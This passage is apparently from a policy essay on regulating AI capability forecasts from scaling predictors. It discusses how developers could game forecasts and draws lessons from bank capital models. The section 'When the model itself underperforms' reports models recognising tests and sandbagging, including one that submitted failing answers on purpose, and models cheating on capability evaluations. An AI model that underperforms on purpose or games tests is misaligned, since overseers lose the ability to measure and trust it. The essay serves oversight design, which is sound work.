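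Approval is better at catching forecasts that are too low, because reviewers can look for them without waiting for someone to be harmed. But the applicants are powerful and come back every year. A developer will know more about its predictor than any visiting team, and it will lobby over the standards, as the insurers did. Florida bars commissioners from contacting the modelling companies directly outside its formal process, which helps. The EPA's public comment periods also help, because they let a company's opponents reply.

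Approving every forecast would take too long, so it would be more practical to approve the predictor, let the developer use it for a fixed period, and suspend the approval if its forecasts become inaccurate. This seems worth the trouble when a forecast could allow a company to postpone safeguards or continue a training run, but it would be excessive when the forecast only triggers a duty to send a notification.

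Some features of the challenge cases would still improve an approval system. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling takes the decision about trade secrets away from the company that owns them, whereas Anthropic decided what to redact from METR's report. The Houston case shows the danger of using a predictor that is too expensive to rerun when someone finds a mistake. Small networks such as NeuNeu are inexpensive to rerun.

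The most useful precedent for third parties is probably Florida's consumer advocate, who sees the model's confidential details and votes on the model on behalf of people who can't. An AI equivalent would also need the power to reopen an approval when a researcher or an employee brings evidence that the forecasts are too low. In Florida, insurers have a reason to object to low forecasts, because an insurer that charges too little may be unable to pay its claims. AI developers have no such reason, so someone else needs to challenge forecasts that are too low.

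## Guarding against manipulation

AI developers often gain from forecasts that are too low, and they usually supply the data and run the predictor themselves, like banks that use in-house models to calculate how much capital they must hold. A developer could change the compute figures and test scores that go into the predictor, or pick a predictor that gives a low forecast. It could also change the target of the forecast by training a model to score badly on the test while keeping the ability the test is meant to measure. Much of this requires no outright lying, because a developer can make many defensible choices that each lower the forecast.

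Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that customers look at the same benchmarks, so a developer that lowers its scores also hurts its reputation. This gives developers some reason not to manipulate tests of general ability. The incentive is much weaker for a test of whether a model can assist with a biological weapon, because a low score there loses the company no customers.

### Changing the inputs

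A developer can lower a forecast that depends on compute simply by understating the compute. Suppose the direct law from compute to accuracy, with the invented exponent of 0.2, predicts a score of 50% from a planned model's true compute. If the developer reports only half of that compute, the forecast falls to 45%. If it underreports compute by 30%, which is within the error that the European Commission accepts in compute estimates, the forecast falls to 47.5%.

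A developer could also dispute how much of its compute counts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that developers could claim they had spread their compute over several models or used much of it inefficiently. Developers can also actually cut training compute without losing capability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much compute some common techniques save.

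| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with help from an existing one | Up to 10-fold |
| Enlarging a model that is already trained | 20 to 76% |
| Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual optimum of compute when the model answers | About 100-fold |

These figures are rough because most of the underlying experiments had other purposes. Companies have ordinary reasons to use all three techniques, such as saving money, so a regulator will rarely be able to prove that a company meant to avoid a rule. It makes more sense to adjust for the techniques regardless of motive, as Pistillo and Villalobos recommend.

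The formula is more vulnerable than NeuNeu to misleading compute accounting because NeuNeu doesn't use total compute. A developer using NeuNeu could still understate how much training remained, however. NCPL has the same weakness as the formula.

Test scores, by contrast, are easier to manipulate with NeuNeu than with a formula. A developer that tested the early versions of its model carelessly would lower NeuNeu's forecast directly. To lower a formula's forecast, it would have to consistently understate the scores of many small models, or leave out the scores that would raise the forecast. A developer might also choose the text on which it measures the token probabilities for NeuNeu. Hu and colleagues trained the network on random stretches of a web-text collection, but a developer could try hundreds of stretches and submit the one with the lowest forecast. The probabilities add little to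 NeuNeu's accuracy, so the effect is probably small with ordinary text, but it could be larger with text chosen to mislead the network.

Developers already select among test results when they want a high score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions privately before releasing Llama 4.

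To measure the benefit of this practice, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margin of error of about 20 points, but a company that can discard the lower score can still get a better ranking from it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers disclosed that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the experiment doesn't depend on their good faith. A developer that wanted to look harmless could just as easily report only the lowest-scoring of several nearly identical versions.

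### When the model itself underperforms

A model might also lower its own scores. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) warns that a model able to do this selectively could stay below regulatory thresholds. To do so, the model must recognize that it is being tested, and Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models often can. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out the correct answers to a test but submitted failing ones after reading that a high score would count against it.

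It is less clear how often recognising a test changes the result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that researchers use one name for several abilities. A developer's assurance that its model "does not recognise tests" therefore means little unless the developer explains which kind of recognition it measured.

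Scores can also be too high. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in the test can appear to have a skill it lacks, which leads to false alarms rather than missed capabilities.

Larger models are better at recognising tests, so a formula fitted to small models is probably less exposed to deliberate underperformance than a predictor that uses the large model's own scores. A model in the first fifth of its training may also be unable to underperform deliberately, which would protect NeuNeu for now.

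### Choosing among five defensible fits

Suppose a developer fits five reasonable formulas to its past runs and reports the lowest forecast. The formulas might differ in the shape of the curve, the smallest run included or the date where a trend changes slope. The choice of date more than doubled Anthropic's estimate of acceleration. Suppose also that the formulas' errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the figure derived earlier for the logistic formula.

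The lowest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so a developer that picks the lowest of five such fits lowers its forecast by about 5.2 points without altering any data. NeuNeu's greater accuracy reduced the safety margin by only 3.2 points, so who picks the fit could matter more than which kind of predictor the rule requires.

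The choice also undermines the margin. With a margin of 7.3 points, a single fit has a 5% chance of falling short by more than the margin. The chance that at least one of five does so is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

and the developer will report that one.

*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulated nearly the same trick. The simulated firm made five estimates with a standard deviation of 4 points and reported the most flattering one. It gained 4.5 points on average, close to the 4.7 that the calculation predicts.

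Real fits share most of their data, so they tend to be wrong together. If the errors of any two fits have a correlation of ρ, the average gain is

$$1.16\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of each fit's errors. The table applies this to the formula and to five versions of NeuNeu, whose errors had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points.

| Correlation between errors | Gain with the formula | Gain with NeuNeu |
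|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 points | 2.9 points |
| 0.5 | 3.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 0.75 | 2.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 0.9 | 1.7 points | 0.9 points |

Under the formula, the gain falls below 3.2 points once the correlation exceeds about 0.63. Fits to the same few dozen runs could easily be more correlated than that, although different curve shapes can diverge sharply when a developer extrapolates far.

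A regulator can benefit from the variety by requiring the average of the five forecasts. If their errors were independent, the standard deviation of the average would be only 2 points, and the 5% margin would shrink from 7.3 points to 3.3. Correlation between the errors reduces this benefit too, but the developer no longer gains by choosing among the forecasts.

### Formulas and networks under attack

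The table makes the network look safer, but it assumes that the developer tries only five versions. NeuNeu is quick to retrain, so a developer could try dozens in a week, varying the past runs, the settings and the random starting point. Hu and colleagues trained five versions that differed only in the starting point, and all had similar average errors, but their forecasts for the next model could still differ.

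Outsiders can also list most of the reasonable formulas and refit them, if they have the runs. They can't do this for networks, because there are too many ways to train one. A developer can therefore manipulate a network it trains more easily than a formula, even if each version of the network is more accurate.

If a regulator trained the predictor on runs from several companies, any company could submit misleading records. A single false record would distort a formula fitted to a handful of runs more than a network trained on thousands, but an outlier is also much easier to notice in a small set.

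By December 2026, searches had found no test in which someone deliberately tried to fool a learned scaling predictor. Hu and colleagues tested NeuNeu on unfamiliar models, but those models' developers weren't trying to mislead it.

The nearest evidence comes from other fields and is mixed. *On Robustness and Generalization of ML-Based Congestion Predictors* (2024) tested networks that predict where the wiring on a computer chip will be too crowded. Small, valid changes to component positions made the predictions badly wrong, and could even make the networks predict no crowding. In *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* (2024), Coalson, Wang and colleagues tampered with the data that a program used to search for good network designs, and were surprised by how well the program held up. Random mislabelling did more damage than their carefully designed attack.

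A developer that proposes to rely on a network should pay for such a test. Testers could try to lower the forecast using only changes the rule permits, and the regulator could add the largest drop they achieve to the safety margin.

### Training a model to score lower

Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish between making a model worse at a benchmark and testing a capable model badly. A developer could do the first by training the model on the benchmark's questions to lower its score. The model might then fail those questions but still help a user who asked for the same thing in other words.

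Training can change a model's score on one test substantially without a matching change elsewhere. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its results on other tasks barely improved. A developer could presumably use training to lower a score too.

The formula and the network are equally exposed to this, since both predict only the score, but an earlier forecast can help catch it. Suppose the forecast was 62% and the finished model scores 52%. The formula's errors have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so a shortfall of 10 points is unusual but possible. NeuNeu's errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the same shortfall is four standard deviations and very hard to explain as bad luck. A more accurate predictor makes deliberate underperformance harder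 to hide, which is an argument for the network separate from narrower margins.

This check fails if the developer suppresses the score from the start of the run, because NeuNeu will continue the low trend. A formula fitted to small models trained without the suppression would still predict the higher score, so having both is useful. A score far below either forecast should lead to an investigation before it releases the developer from a duty.

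### Whether secrecy prevents gaming

A common argument for opaque predictors is that nobody can game a rule they can't see. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) examines the case where everyone can see the rule. A player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. A player called Contestant reads it and may alter their own data, with a deduction from their payoff for doing so. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection is worth −1, so Contestant will alter the data whenever that leads to acceptance and the deduction is less than 2.

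One example is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do better. If the school admits children on that basis, parents will buy books. Suppose the school wants families that had at least 50 books to begin with, and a place is worth the price of 30 more books to parents. The school can require 80. Families that started with at least 50 will buy the rest, and families that started with fewer won't find it worthwhile to buy enough. The rule still sorts families correctly even though it is public.

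A regulator could allow for manipulation by lowering the trigger. If a developer can easily take five points off a forecast, the duty should start five points lower. But a developer that reports honestly then faces the duty too soon. Making manipulation harder is a better solution where possible.

The approach also requires Jury to know what manipulation costs. Hardt and colleagues showed how to efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule when the costs have a simple structure, but proved that for general costs, even approximating the optimal rule well is computationally intractable. In an experiment with spam reviews on a Brazilian social network, their rule beat a standard one even when their cost estimates were somewhat wrong.

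Hardt and colleagues wrote that "Secrecy is not a robust solution", because rules leak and people can learn them from past decisions. They accepted that some cases might still require it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, then measured what secrecy costs the party that keeps the secret. They defined

$$\text{price of opacity} = \text{err}(f, \hat f) - \text{err}(f, f)$$

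where f is the real rule and f̂ is what people believe it to be. The first term is the rate of wrong decisions when people respond to their guess, and the second is the rate when they respond to the published rule.

Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan requests from the lending website Prosper. The imaginary lender used Hardt's kind of rule, which is designed for applicants who adjust their data sensibly. When applicants had to guess the rule from a few examples, the lender's error rate was about 9 points higher than if it had published the rule. With 4,096 examples each, it was still about 4 points higher. The lender turned down many creditworthy applicants who had changed the wrong things or changed too little.

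Secrecy can also help, so this result doesn't prove that publishing is always better. The effect also arises because the lender doesn't know what applicants believe. An AI developer, unlike a loan applicant, has expert staff and may own the predictor. If it does, secrecy hides nothing from the only party with a reason to game the forecast. The developer can run NeuNeu on as many versions of its inputs as it likes, while the regulator sees only the forecast the developer chose to submit.

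Secrecy makes more sense when the regulator holds the predictor. Even then, a developer that could submit thousands of trial plans would learn roughly how the predictor behaves, so the regulator would have to limit queries. The regulator would also face the Houston teachers' objection that people need some way to check a result that counts against them.

Vague rules did not prevent gaming in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), which simulates firms that adapt to regulation. The firms clustered near the legal limit whether the fixed rules were precise or ambiguous. When the rules kept changing, the firms and the regulator kept adapting to each other. A design that responded specifically to signs of gaming reduced both the clustering and the harm to consumers. The paper recommends that firms affected by such a response receive notice and reasons, and be able to ask for a review.

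A regulator can therefore publish the predictor and keep secret only what becomes useless once developers know it, such as test questions and audit dates.

### Hidden tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest the enforcement authority could hold hidden test sets. If a developer trained its model to fail the public questions, the model should do noticeably better on hidden questions of the same kind. They would forbid training on the test to raise or lower scores, and expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to expose violations. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* lists signs that could help, such as correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer, or uneven results on equally hard questions.

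They also propose that if the regulator gets a substantially better score with the method the developer claims to have used, the regulator's score should count. This is a good rule because nobody has to prove intent, and a developer that tests its model badly gains nothing once the regulator repeats the test.

But hidden questions can measure something slightly different from the public ones. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which developers compete on 13 benchmarks. Hiding the questions narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on ten benchmarks but widened it on three. For instance, the hidden version of a clinical reasoning test gave less weight to medical knowledge and more to general reasoning, at which the simulated developers were already strong, so their scores rose although users were no better off.

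The simulation assumes such differences, so it does not show that real hidden tests have them. Still, a regulator should give the public and hidden versions to several models that nobody has reason to manipulate, and check that the results agree.

### Registering forecasts and logging runs

Hidden tests don't stop a developer from fitting its data five ways and reporting the lowest forecast. To address this, the regulator could require the developer to register its forecast in advance. The developer should also register its method before it has the results of the small runs, because otherwise it could try all five fits in private first. The registered method should include the formula or network settings, the rule for leaving out runs, the benchmark and the way of testing. If the developer later finds a better method, it can report forecasts from both methods for the current model and use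 only the new method from the next model on.

Singh and colleagues proposed similar rules for Chatbot Arena. The site would permanently publish every submitted score and limit how many private versions a company could test at once, for example to three.

Registration works only if the developer can't hide runs. The developer could be required to log every training run above a certain size before it starts, and to add the result even if it abandons the run. The regulator could then compare the total compute logged with the cloud provider's records of chip use. If the logged runs account for only 70% of the compute, the developer would have to explain the rest. This would also make it harder for the developer to claim afterwards that the compute went to some other model. The check is weaker for a company that owns its data centres, because it controls both sets of records.

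### Random audits

Someone still has to check the logs and repeat some of the tests. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, a firm reported to a regulator 12 times and overstated its results by 5 points whenever it expected no audit. The regulator never caught the firm when the firm knew the dates of the four audits, but when the regulator drew the dates at random and kept them private, it caught the firm in all 30 simulated histories, even if the firm knew how many audits there would be. It usually did so within the first few reports.

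The simulated regulator always knew the true value, which a real one would have to measure. Leading developers also train few large models, so a regulator may have only one or two chances to catch a false report before it matters. Auditing the small runs and early tests behind each forecast would provide more chances.

Burnat and Davidson also simulated a firm that reduced the sample behind its report from 1,000 cases to 100. The smaller sample widened the regulator's allowance for chance from about 3 points to 10, so a 5-point exaggeration passed every audit. A minimum sample size solved the problem at the first audit. Rules for AI tests should therefore set a minimum number of questions and repeated attempts, so that developers can't widen the allowance by running smaller tests.

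## What bank capital models show

Since the 1990s, bank regulators have let large banks use their own predictions to calculate how much capital they must hold. Capital, the funding that comes from a bank's shareholders, absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. A bank that predicts smaller losses can hold less capital, much as an AI developer that forecasts a weaker model can postpone safeguards. Economists have compared many of the banks' predictions with what happened.

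### How a lower estimate saves money

In 1988, Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, put loans into a few broad groups and gave each group a fixed risk weight. Banks had to hold capital worth 8% of the weighted amount of their loans. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company, however safe the company was. Critics pointed out that a bank could earn more by choosing the riskier loans within a group, without holding more capital.

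Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use an internal ratings-based approach instead. The bank estimates each borrower's probability of default within the next year, and a public formula turns this estimate into a risk weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose in a default.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) gives figures for a typical loan. The bank needs €5.19 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending if it estimates the default probability at 0.38%, and €6.09 if it estimates 0.54%. A bank with €1 billion of capital could therefore make about €19.3 billion of such loans at the lower estimate and €16.4 billion at the higher one. Required capital rises fastest with default probability for the safest borrowers, so a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital when the estimate is already low.

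Supervisors had to approve each model first. The bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. After approval, it had to check the model every year and adjust it if the estimates did not match actual defaults.

### One borrower under two rules

Behn and colleagues studied 1,603 German banks, 45 of which adopted the new approach. Those 45 moved their loans over one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. For several years, each of these banks estimated default probabilities for two sets of loans, but the estimates affected its capital for only one set. Behn and colleagues looked for companies that had loans under both rules in the same year. The estimates for each company should have been about the same, since they all concerned its chance of default.

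The estimates were 22 to 29% lower for loans where they determined how much capital banks had to hold. Yet banks charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests they knew about the risk. Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates and could do so for only a small part of the sample. But losses on those loans were at least as high as on loans under the old rules, which is consistent with the higher rates.

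The table divides the loans under the new approach into four groups of equal size, by the default probability that the bank reported.

| Reported default probability | Actual default rate, relative to the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, from the bank's estimate | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 times | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.9 | €7.8 |
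| 0.4 to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.5 | €14.3 |

The underestimates were largest where they saved the most capital. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for their unsecured lending, 76% more. The financial crisis can't easily explain this bias, because the same banks' estimates for loans still under the old rules did not have it, and the pattern continued through the recovery.

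The estimate for an existing loan did not change significantly when its portfolio moved to the new approach, so banks do not appear to have lowered their old estimates. But estimates for loans made in the year after the reform were too low by a wider margin than those for loans made in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to record unfavourable impressions of a borrower, such as doubts about its managers, once those impressions raised their capital requirements. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people start using it as a target.

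An AI developer's record of good forecasts before a rule took effect is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasts could get worse under the rule even if nobody changed the predictor, because staff would have a new reason to be careless with the scores that go into it.

### Different banks rating the same loan

*Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the default probabilities that 15 very large US banks estimated for loans they held in common, using data on 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. It used the median estimate for each loan as a benchmark and found that banks with less capital tended to report lower estimates. The gap between a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach a percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33%.

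Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low risk estimates remained after they controlled for each bank's lasting characteristics. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because optimistic banks both hold little capital and report little risk. The estimates from poorly capitalized banks also explained less of the variation in the interest rates those banks set, so they seem to have contained less real information.

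This evidence is thinner than the German evidence. On average, only 2.4 banks gave estimates for the same loan, and comparing them can show that one bank's estimate is lower than another's but not which is right. Banks also disagree for honest reasons. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found large differences among nine US banks, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) connects such differences to banks' credit models, incentives and private information. A regulator would need to see a pattern over many loans before concluding that a bank was gaming the rules.

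An AI regulator could borrow the method by asking the developer, an outside evaluator and its own staff to forecast the same model's capabilities. Plosser and Santos warn that banks may respond to formal comparisons by reporting what they expect other banks to report. To avoid this, the forecasters should submit their forecasts without seeing each other's.

### Trading losses and JPMorgan's spreadsheet

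Banks also predict how much they could lose from trading. If a bank's daily value at risk is $10 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. Value at risk is much like the upper limit of a capability forecast, except that a new result arrives every trading day.

*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted the days on which banks' losses exceeded their own predictions. Banks had substantially more of these days in the quarter after their equity capital fell. In the paper's first draft, from 2014, the number tripled after a fall of one standard deviation. Under-reporting was especially frequent when the whole financial system was under strain, which is when regulators most need accurate figures.

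Even an honest bank will have extra misses if markets unexpectedly become more volatile. Begley and colleagues therefore tried to separate errors due to model quality from those due to incentives. They also used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly, which strengthens the case that banks were trying to save capital. Banks can do some of this without false data. Those with less capital tend to choose less conservative ways of simulating market movements, just as a developer might choose the most favourable of several defensible fits.

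JPMorgan Chase changed its value-at-risk model for one office in January 2012, after the office's credit derivative trades had pushed the whole bank over its risk limit. A US Senate investigation found that the new model cut the office's reported risk overnight from $132 million to $66 million. The trades eventually lost about $6 billion, and JPMorgan returned to the old model in May.

JPMorgan's own inquiry found that the new model ran on spreadsheets, which staff updated partly by copying and pasting. One step mistakenly divided a change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which probably halved the measure of volatility. The inquiry also found some evidence that the bank's model reviewers had hurried because the office was pressing them for approval.

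If JPMorgan had kept running the old model alongside the new one, managers would still have seen a figure about twice as high as the new model's. The same precaution would help when a developer changes its predictor just as a forecast approaches the trigger.

### Whether opacity or incentive did the harm

These predictors gave estimates that were too low even though people could read the individual models. None was a neural network, and a typical default model was a regression relating past defaults to figures from company accounts, such as sales growth and debt. Supervisors had examined the German models before banks could use them, and the error at JPMorgan was a wrong division in a spreadsheet. Many banks did have more than a hundred models, with thousands of parameters in total, so nobody could easily oversee the whole collection.

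The incentive therefore seems to have caused most of the harm. The best evidence is that the German banks' estimates lacked the same bias where they did not affect capital.

It also mattered how little outsiders knew about the borrowers. In the German data, the bias was worse under the advanced version of the approach, which left more of the estimates to the bank. It was milder for the few companies with a public credit rating, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with the rating. Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low estimates was concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know little. In each case, low estimates were hard to challenge because outsiders couldn't check the facts that went into the model.

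If AI developers behave like banks, requiring a formula instead of a neural network won't do much to prevent low forecasts. An independent check of the training runs and test scores behind the forecast would help more. The bank studies don't show that opaque models are harmless, though, because none compared readable and opaque models under the same incentive.

Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler rules with less discretion for banks could work better. Requiring simpler models is a different proposal, because a bank can still choose the data for a one-line regression. Under a fixed risk weight, the bank has no estimate to bias. Fixed weights bring back the old problem that safe and risky loans need the same capital, and Behn and colleagues did not try to weigh this drawback against the benefit.

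### A floor under the banks' estimates

In 2017, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the Basel agreements, limited how much a bank could gain from using its own models. Under its output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the total under the standard approach. If the standard approach gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, so it gains nothing by lowering its estimates further. A bank whose models give €95 billion can still gain by lowering its estimates until they reach €72.5 billion.

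For the safest quarter of the German loans, the banks held €1.9 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending, against €8 under the standard approach. A floor on each loan of 72.5% of the standard requirement would have required €5.8, close to the €6.1 that actual defaults implied. But the real floor applies only to a bank's total, so a bank can offset very low figures on some loans with higher figures on others. The floor also penalizes a bank whose loans really are that safe.

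The EU began phasing the floor in at 50% in January 2025 and scheduled the full 72.5% for 2030. The UK scheduled its version to start in 2027. US regulators instead proposed in March 2026 to end the internal-model approaches to credit risk for the largest banks. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), banks with at least $700 billion in assets would use a single set of mostly standardized methods. They could still use their own models for some trading risks, and Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* notes that the 72.5% floor would not apply to those. Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman* on 1 December that the Federal Reserve expected to vote on the final rules by the end of the year.

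A scaling commitment could limit a network in a similar way. Suppose the formula forecasts 58% and the developer's network forecasts 50%. If the rule lets the network lower the forecast by at most 3 points, the developer has to use 55%. Regulators set the weights in Basel's standard approach, but a developer usually fits the formula to its own runs, so a developer that can push the formula's forecast down can lower the floor as well.

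### Giving up on models of rare losses

The Basel Committee went further with operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits, failed computer systems and similar events. Under the old rules, a bank could use its own model to estimate the annual loss it would exceed in only one year in a thousand. Few banks had more than about a decade of good data, and banks' methods varied so much that supervisors couldn't compare the results.

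The 2017 agreement replaced internal models here with a formula based on the bank's income and, in some countries, its past losses. The US proposal would do the same, according to FDIC (2026), one of the agencies proposing it. The formula is about as crude a measure of risk as training compute is of capability, but a bank can't reduce its capital requirement by adjusting a model.

Forecasting a leading AI model's capabilities is more like forecasting a bank's operational losses than its daily trading losses, because there are so few past cases of the same size. For the strictest requirements, a rule-writer might reasonably decide that no forecasting method has a good enough record, and rely on compute thresholds and direct tests instead.

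### The traffic-light test

For trading risk, the Basel Committee kept internal models and added a backtest with automatic penalties. Each bank counts its misses over 250 trading days, meaning the days when its loss exceeded its 99% value at risk. An accurate model should have about 2.5. Up to four misses put the bank in the green zone. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where it usually has to hold more capital. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where supervisors presume that the model is faulty. In the original 1996 version, a bank's capital requirement was three times its value at risk, or four times if it was in the red zone.

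The test works because 250 results are enough to tell a good model from a bad one. If the misses are independent, an accurate model would land in the red zone about once in 4,000 years. A model that misses on 5% of days instead of 1% would land there in 80% of years and reach at least the yellow zone almost every year.

AI developers have far fewer results. Suppose a developer has made 20 forecasts with a safety margin that should allow a miss 5% of the time, so the regulator expects one miss. If the regulator sounds the alarm at four misses, an accurate predictor will set it off only 1.6% of the time. But if the predictor really misses 20% of the time, the chance of an alarm is

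$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.2^{k}\, 0.8^{20-k} \approx 59\%$$

In about four cases out of ten, the regulator would therefore keep trusting a predictor that misses four times as often as it should. An alarm at three misses would catch 79% of such predictors, but it would also go off for 7.5% of accurate ones. The table shows how strongly these rates depend on the number of forecasts.

| Number of forecasts | Misses that set off the alarm | Chance of an alarm if the predictor misses 5% of the time | Chance if it misses 20% of the time |
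|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 26% |
| 20 | 4 | 1.6% | 59% |
| 50 | 7 | 1.2% | 90% |

These figures assume that the forecasts are independent, and 20 benchmark scores from two or three training runs are not.

A regulator can learn more from a short record by looking at the size of the errors than by only counting misses. The logistic formula's errors, for example, have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, and it needs a margin of 7.3 points. If all its forecasts became about 3.6 points too low, its miss rate would rise from 5% to 20%. The average of 20 independent errors has a standard deviation of only about 1 point, so a shift of 3.6 points would be easy to see. With the same 1.6% false alarm rate, a test of the average error would detect the shift 93% of the time, compared with 59% for counting misses. With five forecasts, the test of the average would detect it only about 36%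 of the time. This test is also less useful against a predictor that is usually right but sometimes far too low.

The chance of detection also affects how large a penalty has to be. Plosser and Santos point out that the rules for credit models specified no penalty for poor performance. Sizova's paper on trading risk examines how a regulator could set capital requirements and penalties together so that a bank does best by reporting truthfully. If a regulator catches a developer's low forecasts 59% of the time, the penalty has to be at least 1.7 times the developer's gain to remove the incentive. If the detection rate is 26%, the penalty has to be almost four times the gain. A penalty that large would be unfair to a developer that forecast honestly but had bad luck, so it would be better to make detection more likely.

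### The Federal Reserve's own models

In its annual stress test, which dates from the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve also uses its own models to estimate what large banks would lose in a severe recession. The results help set each bank's capital requirement through an extra amount called the stress capital buffer. For years, the Federal Reserve described its models in general terms and kept many details secret, partly so that banks couldn't arrange their assets to suit the test without becoming safer.

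Banking groups sued the Federal Reserve over its stress tests in December 2024. According to Hintze (2026), they complained that opaque models made the results volatile. In October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish the models and invite comment. RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment* (2025) quotes Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, who argued that capital requirements should not escape "meaningful public scrutiny". Her colleague Michael Barr voted against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicted that banks would game the published models and that the test would become an "ossified exercise" that gave false comfort.

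In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) kept the existing buffers in place until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that took public comments into account. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) objected that banks' requirements would depend on outdated results, and said this was the stagnation he had expected.

The Federal Reserve adopted the final stress test rules on 30 September 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the vote was 6 to 1. Barr cast the only vote against. The public can now comment every year on the hypothetical recessions and on the models, and the Federal Reserve will average each bank's results over two years. A Chinese news report by 鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, adds that the public will comment on significant changes to the models and that the averaging starts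 in 2028. The Federal Reserve expects year-to-year swings in capital requirements to fall by about half, with little effect on their overall level. It is too early to know whether banks will game the models.

Copying these reforms for AI would be risky. Keeping a bank's buffer unchanged for an extra year may do little harm if its business changes slowly, but METR's forecast of AI time horizons proved far too low within twenty months. An AI regulator could publish its predictor and invite comments, but it should be able to update the predictor before dealing with them.

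Averaging is a bad fit too. It removes some of the noise from a bank's results, which may rise or fall from year to year, but AI test scores mostly rise. If a developer's models gain 10 points a year on a test, a two-year average will be 5 points too low, which could use up the whole safety margin.

### New guidance on model risk

Proposals for AI oversight often cite SR 11-7, 2011 guidance on how US banks should manage the risk of relying on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced it on 17 April 2026.

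The new guidance still covers how banks should develop, test and monitor models, including ones they buy from other companies. But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the agency that supervises national banks, says that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticize a bank for failing to follow it. The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use them.

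A scaling law fitted to past runs would probably count as a model under the new definition, which includes complex methods that use statistics to turn data into estimates. A rule-writer who wants developers to follow similar practices would have to write them into the commitment as binding requirements.

SR 11-7 is best known for the idea of "effective challenge", that qualified people who did not build a model should examine it critically and have enough influence to get it changed. JPMorgan's model review group approved the faulty spreadsheet in January 2012, nine months after the guidance came out.

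## Writing the forecast into a commitment

A rule-writer who has both a formula and a network doesn't have to discard one of them. The rule can:

- make the formula binding and treat the network as advice
- make the network binding once it has passed a validation test
- start the duty when either predictor reaches its trigger
- use the formula as a baseline and let the network make the rule stricter, never looser
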